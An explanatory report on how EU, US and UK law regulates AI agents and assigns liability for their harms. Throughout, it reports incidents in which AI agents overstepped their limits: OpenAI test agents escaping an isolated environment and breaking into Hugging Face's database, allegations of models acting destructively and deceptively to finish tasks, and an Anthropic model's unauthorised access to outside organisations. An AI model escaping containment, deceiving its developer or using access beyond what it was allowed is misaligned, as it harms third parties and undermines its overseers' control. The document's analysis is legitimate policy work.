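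Senator Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The official record lists no co-sponsor. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, says the introduced version places duties on agents "and, effectively, their providers". It adds that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

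### States that rule out AI personhood

At least three US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a "person" in 2023. In 2024, Utah prohibited its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, marrying, or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It would also make owners and users responsible for harm that their AI causes. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of December 2026, when Ohio's two-year legislative session ends. A similar Missouri bill lapsed in May 2025.

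O'Keefe and colleagues propose duties without personhood, so a law against AI personhood would not necessarily block their plan. North Dakota would still need new legislation to adopt it, because its statutes that impose duties on "a person" do not cover AI agents. An A-corp might be lawful in Utah, since the legal person would be the corporation and not the AI running it, but Ohio's bill would prevent an AI from managing one.

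None of these state measures conflicts directly with Warner's draft bill, which gives agents duties without making them persons. The bill would override state law only where the two were inconsistent.

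## What can a regulator do under each design?

No legislature has made an AI agent a legal person, so a regulator that wants to stop an agent has to act on the software or on a company. A law built around products lets the regulator order a company to correct an agent, take it off sale or switch it off. A law built around companies lets the regulator examine how a developer runs its business and fine it for breaking its own safety plan.

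### Taking a product off the market

Many of the regulators' powers under the AI Act come from the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which national inspectors also use to check toys and electrical goods. Under Article 14 of that Regulation, an authority can demand documents, inspect a company's premises unannounced, buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. If it has no other effective way to remove a serious risk, it can require a warning on the website or app that offers the product. If the company does not comply, the authority can make internet companies restrict access to the site or app. Article 74 of the AI Act adds access to training data and, if tests and documents have not shown whether the system complies, to source code.

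Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, and an authority finds that the recruiter's agent from the earlier example marks down applicants over 50. Under Article 79, it can order the software seller to correct, withdraw or recall the agent within 15 working days at most. The seller must do this for every copy it has supplied in the EU, not just the recruiter's. If the seller does nothing, the authority can ban the agent from its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. Article 82 also lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or rights.

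The main advantage of acting on the product is that the authority doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. But a recall also takes the agent away from customers who never used it for hiring, and the seller could then release a replacement that it had developed just as badly.

For general-purpose models, these powers belong to the Commission, which uses them through its AI Office. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the four articles that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can impose fines under Article 101.

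### National authorities and the AI Office

The original *EU AI Act* let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose model. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) extended this to systems and models developed by different companies in the same corporate group, so a laboratory can't avoid the AI Office's supervision by selling its products through a subsidiary. It also added AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and made the AI Office the only authority for all the systems it supervises under these rules.

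National authorities continue to supervise AI systems in areas that already have specialised supervisors, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, courts and banks. They also supervise most deployers.

| Product | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises a business that buys it |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's general-purpose model | AI Office | Depends on the system the business builds |
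| The laboratory's own hiring agent | AI Office | National authority |
| Another firm's hiring agent, built on that model | National authority | National authority |
| A bank's own credit scorer | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor, if the buyer is a bank |

An investigation of the recruiter's agent could therefore involve the AI Office for the model and a national authority for the agent and the recruiter. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division and could delay intervention. If a national authority suspects a system that the AI Office supervises, it can only ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to reply. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. In an emergency like that, the AI Office would have to act on its own initiative, which the Omnibus allows.

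The new Article 75a sets out how the AI Office can investigate these systems. The office can order a company to explain its system and preserve data, inspect its books, question staff and seal its offices. It can start this work before opening a formal investigation. A bank supervisor would do much of the same, although the underlying rules mainly concern products. The office must share its preliminary findings with the company before deciding that it has broken the rules, and must notify a country's national authority before taking a system off the market there.

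### Holding a company to its own safety plan

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company promises in its framework to arrange two rounds of outside testing before a release but arranges only one, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt.

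The weakness is that the company writes its own promises. It will be harder for a regulator to show that a company broke a promise to do "appropriate" testing than a promise to do two rounds of testing. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover, but it gives no official the power to reject a framework for being too weak.

The EU has a similar mechanism that deals with this problem better. Under Article 75b, a company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. The office must reject commitments that would not ensure compliance. But a company can offer commitments only after the office has begun an investigation, whereas California's developers need a framework from the start.

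SB 53 gives California no power to withdraw a model, and its penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Birch, the imaginary firm with one big model and revenues of $20 million, must report safety incidents but would face no penalty under SB 53 itself for failing to do so. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

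### Fines for a company with €10 billion in turnover

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

| Rule | Maximum |
|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited practices (7%) | €700 million |
| AI Act, duties of model providers (3%) | €300 million |
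| AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems (3%) | €300 million |
| AI Act, misleading an authority about a system (1%) | €100 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

If a dollar is treated as equal to a euro, California would have to prove 300 violations to reach the EU's €300 million, and New York 101. SB 53 bases the amount on the severity of the violation but doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether ten weeks of ignoring a framework is one violation or many. A single $1 million penalty is 0.01% of this company's turnover, so bad publicity would probably worry the company more.

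A federal bill proposed by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would raise the American figures, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). At the maximum rate, penalties for one violation would reach $300 million after 1,200 days.

The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order about a system. The European Union capped this penalty at 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", calculated per day. The wording is clumsy, but the sensible reading is 5% of an average day's turnover. The company in the example turns over about €27.4 million on an average day, so its penalty could reach about €1.4 million a day. Article 101 has no daily penalty for model providers.

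Small firms get a reduced maximum fine for breaching the rules on systems, but not for breaching the rules on general-purpose models. Under the rules on systems, a small company's maximum is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, so a firm with €2 million in turnover risks at most €60,000 for most breaches. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, has no such reduction. If the same firm provided one of these models, its maximum would be €15 million, or more than seven years of its turnover, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be very unlikely to demand that much.

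### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills gives the date as 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

Two incidents from the summer, the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, soon became the main test of the new powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices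 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

Before it can fine either company, the Commission has to show that the Act applies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers quoted in the press think this exclusion covers the incidents. The exclusion doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not easily fit that definition.

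The Commission has a better argument if the agents ran on an experimental version of a model already on sale. Under its 2025 guidelines, everything a developer builds from one large training run counts as a single model, and the developer is expected to manage systemic risks throughout that model's life, so the duties in Article 55 could apply. The argument is much weaker if the agents ran on an entirely new model.

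California has moved faster by using older laws. The state opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

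OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court, but they illustrate actor-centred enforcement. The state's case is about how OpenAI tested and monitored its models, and it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had put any of them on the market. California is also seeking an injunction, which could change how the company works, whereas SB 53 provides only for penalties.

The complaint also shows how much an investigation of a company's conduct depends on that company's cooperation. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The EU can fine a model provider that refuses a request under Article 91 or gives a false answer. For AI systems, Article 75a lets a company decline a simple request but requires it to obey a formal decision.

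### Proving what caused an incident

A regulator first has to learn that an incident happened. Article 73 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

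Deadlines like these don't help if the company hasn't noticed anything. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU found out from "a company blog post".

SB 53 might not have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a frontier model, but only if this causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so California would have to rely on the second test.

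When several firms supplied parts of a system, even a report filed quickly may not identify the cause of a failure. Suppose the recruiter's agent rejects a qualified accountant because it wrongly attributes a fraud conviction to her. The profile service may have returned another woman's record, the model may have misread the right one, or the seller's software may have mixed up two applicants. Each company holds only some of the logs, and each has a reason to suspect the others.

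The regulator often does not need to establish which part failed, because most fines punish a breach of duty and do not require proof that the breach caused harm. If the seller's agent kept no logs, the regulator could fine the seller for that alone. It could also order the seller to withdraw the agent, since an agent that invents criminal records is a risk whatever the cause.

But if the profile service was at fault, ordering the withdrawal of one agent would not protect applicants from other agents that use the same service. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, which may help it notice when several products fail because of the same model. The channel is not meant to cover tool suppliers, so a faulty profile service could go unnoticed for longer.

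### Developers outside the EU

The AI Office can inspect only premises "located in the Union". Most of the leading AI laboratories have their headquarters and computers in the United States or China, so inspectors could visit a sales office in Dublin or Paris but not the room where a model was trained. The Act partly compensates by requiring foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps documents and answers questions, though providers of many open-source models are exempt. The Commission can also test a model from Brussels through its programming interface.

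Collecting a fine is harder if the developer has no money in Europe, because courts elsewhere don't usually enforce another government's regulatory fines. A company with large European sales will probably pay to protect them. If a company has few sales there, the Commission's best option is to restrict the model's availability. Acting on the product has the advantage of requiring no help from a foreign court, but a restriction can't stop a foreign company's agent from attacking a European computer.

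OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a California state court can order them to hand over documents or change their practices. California's SB 53 would be much less useful against a laboratory in Hangzhou.

### Recalling a model that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own computers can obey a recall by switching the model off. This doesn't work once the company has published the model's weights, because anyone may have copied them, and the company has no list of the copies and no way to disable them.

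If the Commission orders a developer to recall a downloadable model that helps people break into computer networks, the developer can delete its own copy and warn users, and the Commission can press hosting sites to remove theirs. A software seller that has built a product on the model is itself a provider under the Act, so the authorities can act against that product. But someone who runs the model at home for personal reasons isn't a deployer, and no order under the Act would bind them, while a criminal would ignore an order anyway.

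EU legislators have acknowledged the problem in one narrow area, the new ban on AI-generated intimate images. Under the recital on the ban, a provider should correct a system when users get around its safeguards, but only through measures that are reasonable given its method of release, "such as open-source releases". The recital doesn't explain which measures would be reasonable once a system has been published, and the Omnibus has no similar rule for other dangers.

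An actor-centred law can't retrieve the copies either, but it can require a developer to assess the danger and justify its decision before publishing the weights, while the release can still be prevented. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model, but no state official has to approve the release. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk also require an assessment, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. To use that power in time, the Commission would need to know about the model and have people who can test it.

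### Too few inspectors

The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, before it gained powers to fine model providers and before the Omnibus also gave it sole responsibility for many AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising agents requires deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments are struggling to provide.

The Omnibus promises the office "adequate resources" but gives no figure, and the funding is subject to the EU's normal budget process. The office can appoint outside experts and charge a company for the cost of investigating its breaches. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so they do not by themselves give the office more money for inspectors.

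National authorities are further behind. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name a single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of one by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing. The first high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. Since the recruiter and most other deployers will answer to these authorities, an applicant's protection could depend heavily on which country the recruiter is in.

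Regulators will also have to work out which systems they must supervise. In its 2023 study of 106 AI uses, the German institute appliedAI classed 18% as high-risk and could not clearly classify nearly 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to about 58%. The final text and the Commission's draft guidelines have since clarified some of the categories, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to the current law, but they do explain why an authority might spend much of its time on arguments about scope. Article 80 lets the authority challenge a provider that has wrongly classed its system as low-risk, but only after someone has noticed the system.

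Because staff are scarce, regulators rely heavily on what companies tell them. In an October interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had criticised the Commission's enforcement as too weak. An open letter summarised by Uuk asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Building this capacity seems more urgent than raising fines. The Commission can already fine the company in the example up to €300 million by its own decision, but it would first have to find the breach and gather enough evidence for the fine to survive a challenge in the Court of Justice.

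The AI Office has a fairly generous five years from the end of a continuing breach to fine the provider of a system it supervises. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help an understaffed office finish a complicated case, but an agent's developer might replace the agent many times before the office reached a decision.

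## Who pays when an agent causes harm that nobody intended?

A regulator's fine goes to the government, so it doesn't compensate a company whose computers an AI agent has broken into. To recover its losses, the company has to sue, and in most cases it must show that the defendant meant to do harm or was careless. If the agent chose the target itself, the company will struggle to prove intent, and most evidence of carelessness is in the developer's files.

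### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model could hack. City & State PA (2026) reports that the models got out of a supposedly isolated environment and into Hugging Face's production database.

California's lawsuit does not depend on anyone at OpenAI having ordered the attack, which the state's Attorney General calls "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task. It says the company still left out the safeguards it puts on released models, used a test environment with exploitable flaws, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

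The state is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, although its allegations resemble negligence. Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water, and California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI meant to attack anyone. The nuisance claim fits the facts less well because the agents attacked one company rather than the public at large. The state argues in its complaint that any service with an internet connection could be at risk next time, and that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks, including on foreign government databases of health information.

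In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That could become a defence in a negligence case, because courts often judge a company's care against its industry's normal practice, though they don't have to. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two American tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tug owners at the time did not supply radios, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution.

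Hugging Face would not necessarily receive compensation even if California won its whole case. The state is seeking civil penalties, an injunction and abatement, which means making the defendant remove the nuisance. Other states are also looking mainly at harm to the public. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena. Hugging Face would probably need to bring its own claim to recover its losses from the attack.

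### A hacking law written for human intruders

The most obvious basis for such a claim is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, under which victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Some other offences cover reckless or even accidental damage, but only if the intruder accessed the computer intentionally.

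OpenAI's engineers meant to run a test, not to enter Hugging Face's computers. A company's intent usually comes from its employees, so OpenAI may also have lacked the intent the Act requires. The agents chose a target and spent days getting in, which would be strong evidence of intent if a human hacker had done it. But the Act applies to people, companies and other legal entities, so it doesn't cover agents.

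Hugging Face can't sue under the Act for carelessness, because the Act rules out lawsuits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A prosecutor's best argument might rest on the phrase "ignored or missed" in California's complaint. If OpenAI's staff knew that agents were entering other companies' systems and let the test continue, a court could treat that as close to intent. If they failed to notice, that was carelessness, and the Act probably doesn't apply.

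Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes the quotation from a Bloomberg report. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds serious gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

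Weil's warning is probably too pessimistic in Hugging Face's case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. But he said state tort law, which covers compensation for harm, is flexible enough to apply to AI (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Under tort law, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was negligent in testing dangerous models without adequate containment.

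Hugging Face would still have to prove what a reasonable laboratory would have done and how OpenAI fell short, using evidence that is mostly inside OpenAI. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and a hacked company's losses are often mainly the cost of investigating and rebuilding. Because a claim is possible but not dependable, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for changes to the law.

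### Four American answers

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, think existing liability law works better. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that describes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law does not generally impose strict liability for software, so Congress or the courts would have to change it for Bessent's statement to be true.

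In October the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". This may pressure companies that want the government's goodwill, but it doesn't give victims grounds to sue.

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) want to fix the hacking law's problem with intent. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). An operator would be liable if it ran an agent despite knowing of the risk, and a developer would be liable if it left out reasonable safeguards.

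Roll Call reports that Hawley spoke of "reckless" design and deployment when he announced the bill. A reckless developer knows about a danger and goes ahead anyway, whereas a developer that never thought of an obvious safeguard is only negligent. The reasonable-safeguards test would therefore cover more developers than Hawley's announcement suggested. The bill concerns hacking, so it would not help the accountant from the earlier example, whom a recruiter's agent rejected because it wrongly linked her to a fraud conviction.

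Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, from October, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties have a particularly good argument for protection because, unlike customers, they cannot refuse an AI company's terms. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in OpenAI's test. The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

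The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. The bill would also require foreign developers to name a representative in the United States, so a person harmed by an agent built in Hangzhou would have someone to serve with legal papers, though collecting money from the developer could still be difficult.

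The AI LEAD Act would make a deployer liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Barnes & Thornburg adds that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent. The bill would therefore direct most claims towards the developer and keep the deployer partly as a substitute for a developer that is unavailable or insolvent.

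| Approach | What the developer owes | What the operator or deployer owes |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Whatever existing law requires, usually reasonable care | The same |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reasonable safeguards against hacking | Not to run an agent despite knowing of the risk |
| CLAIM Act draft | Compensation for harm, even after taking reasonable care | Not the draft's main concern |
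| AI LEAD Act | A product without defects, and adequate warnings | Not to modify the product substantially or misuse it intentionally |

Suppose OpenAI had contained its test as well as anyone knew how, but the agents had escaped through a flaw no engineer could have been expected to find, and the attack had cost Hugging Face $5 million. Hugging Face would bear the whole loss under negligence law or the Hawley and Murphy bill, whereas OpenAI would pay under Trahan's draft.

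The result under the AI LEAD Act is harder to predict. Product liability normally applies to companies that sell or distribute something, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models. The bill may still cover that model because, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, its definition of a developer includes someone who designs a system for "the person's own personal or commercial use". But a court would have to decide whether an unreleased model that escaped was defective. The committee's list of who may sue includes attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies, so Hugging Face might have to persuade an attorney general to bring the case.

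American courts have started to apply product law to AI without waiting for Congress. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. That case concerned the death of a boy who had used a publicly released product, so it is a limited guide to a break-in during a laboratory's internal test.

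### Software as a product in the EU

The EU has applied strict liability to defective products since 1985, but it was long unclear whether software counted as a product. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. According to the directive's recitals, the provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as its manufacturer. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

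Under the directive, a victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

Several of the directive's rules suit agents better than the AI Act's do. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software or updates it still controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an agent's memory gradually made it dangerous, the manufacturer could not rely on a clean test result from six months earlier.

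The directive also covers the makers of defective components, which can include software and connected digital services. The developer of the model inside an agent could be liable alongside the company that sold the agent. A tool supplier could also be liable if the seller had built the supplier's service into its product, even though the AI Act gives such a supplier no role of its own. A victim may claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, which must then divide the cost among themselves. None of them can use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

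Victims also get help with evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and it must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Some cases are so technically complex that proving a defect, or its link to the damage, would be excessively difficult. The court must then presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely. A judge might therefore not need to know exactly which step in an agent's reasoning went wrong.

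However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. If a personal agent wipes a family's photographs, its manufacturer may have to pay. If the same agent spends €3,000 on the wrong laptop, the directive does not cover the loss because it is purely financial. The rejected accountant has no claim under the directive either, unless the episode damages her health.

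Hugging Face would be worse off under the directive than under ordinary negligence law, because companies cannot claim under the directive. An individual whose private data the agents had destroyed could claim, but a manufacturer is not liable for a product it had not put on the market or into service. OpenAI could say it had done neither with an experimental model.

Manufacturers also have a defence if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a new kind of misbehaviour by its agent. Each incident that laboratories publish makes that argument harder to sustain. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

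### What Europe lost with the AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive says little about businesses that use AI without making or modifying it. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue those businesses as well as developers. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

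The AI Liability Directive would still have required claimants to show that the defendant was at fault under national law, rather than introducing strict liability. Two rules would have made claims easier to prove. First, a court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing the damage, and presumed a breach of duty if the company refused. Second, once the claimant had shown that the company was at fault and that its fault had probably influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the output.

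Suppose the instructions for the recruiter's agent required a person to check every match with a criminal record, and the recruiter ignored them. Under the directive, the accountant would have had to prove this, that the missing check probably affected the result, and that the result cost her money. The recruiter would then have had to show that a check would have made no difference. Without the directive, she may have to prove that a check would have made a difference, using logs that belong to the recruiter.

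She still has other options. The EU's data protection law lets people claim compensation for unlawful handling of their personal data, and a company that has broken the rules must prove it was not responsible for the damage. EU equality law also makes it easier to prove discrimination at work. The directive's withdrawal is more serious for people whose harm neither law covers, and for businesses such as Hugging Face, which could have used its rules but can't claim under the Product Liability Directive. Their claims now depend on each country's law on fault.

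### A deployer cannot blame the agent's autonomy

The four British regulators that work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) say that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the firm that deploys it. They cover competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

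On this view, a bank whose agent moved a customer's money to the wrong account could not defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision by itself. Air Canada unsuccessfully made a similar argument about its chatbot. The statement explains existing rules and creates no new right to compensation, so the customer would still need a claim under, for example, contract or data protection law. In November, the DRCF (2026) followed up with a letter to ministers on what its members expect of firms launching these agents.

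A German court reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) connects the ruling to an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company is not liable for what its callers say, but a newspaper is liable for what it prints because it chooses the words. A search engine that lists other people's pages somewhat resembles a carrier, while one that writes its own summary looks more like a newspaper. The same reasoning should apply to an agent that writes and sends an email for a business.

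Google both developed its summaries and showed them to the public, so the court did not need to choose between developer and deployer. The recruiter's agent involves several companies, and neither the ruling nor the British statement settles how they should share the cost. If the deployer has to compensate the victim first, it may try to recover the money from the software seller, and its chances will depend largely on their contract.

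### Strict liability for developers

Weil's main argument for strict liability is that the law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a company blasting with dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a tiger. Both have to pay for injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions.

Under the Restatement (Third), an influential American summary of tort law, such an activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil considers the first condition clearly met, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but expects a dispute over the second. The requirement of physical harm is another obstacle. An agent that shuts down a hospital could easily cause such harm, but one that only copies a company's database might not.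 A legislature that wants strict liability in both cases should therefore write it into a statute rather than wait for the courts.

The economic case for strict liability concerns the risk that remains after a company has taken reasonable care. Suppose a laboratory plans a test that, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $500,000. Under negligence law, the laboratory would pay none of it, so it could profit from running the test even if it expected to gain only $100,000. Under strict liability, it would run the test only if it expected to gain more than $500,000 and had no cheaper, safer way to learn the same thing.

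Strict liability also makes victims less dependent on the developer's files. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, argues that victims can't prove negligence when the decisions about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few laboratories. The California case supports this argument. An attorney general with subpoena powers accused OpenAI of withholding information, and a small company with an ordinary lawsuit is unlikely to have much more success in obtaining it.

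Opponents fear that heavier liability would slow down American AI. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Hawley's bills would set back both the technology and the economy. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues more narrowly that it is too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI are still forming, and that differing state rules would hurt small developers most. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Frazier's argument.

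Frazier's point about small developers is a good reason to prefer a single federal rule, or to limit strict liability to the most capable models. But his point about unsettled norms is a better objection to negligence than to strict liability. In a negligence case, a jury must decide what a careful AI laboratory would have done, which is difficult if the industry hasn't settled on what careful practice is. Under strict liability, the jury only needs to know what the AI did and what damage followed.

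A legislature could make negligence more predictable by specifying some of the precautions, though only for dangers that legislators have thought of. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). If the bill became law, a victim could point to a missing shutdown mechanism as evidence of negligence.

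Strict liability and negligence are both inadequate for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $300 million on removing the risk, even though that is far less than the expected damage.

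In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable" because a victim could not sue or collect the money. He proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the company also risked a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face might be such a case, since the same agents could presumably have entered a more dangerous system. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and two experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. Regulation before the event is more suitable for risks of this size.

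### Negligence for most deployers

The arguments for strict liability are weaker for a business that only uses an agent. A ten-person recruitment firm can't inspect or repair the model, and paying for a defect it couldn't have found may bankrupt it. The firm's own decisions are also easier to judge in court, where a lawyer can ask who connected the agent to the applicant database, whether the firm followed the instructions and whether anyone read the rejections before they went out. Negligence seems the better rule here, with help for victims who need to see the firm's logs.

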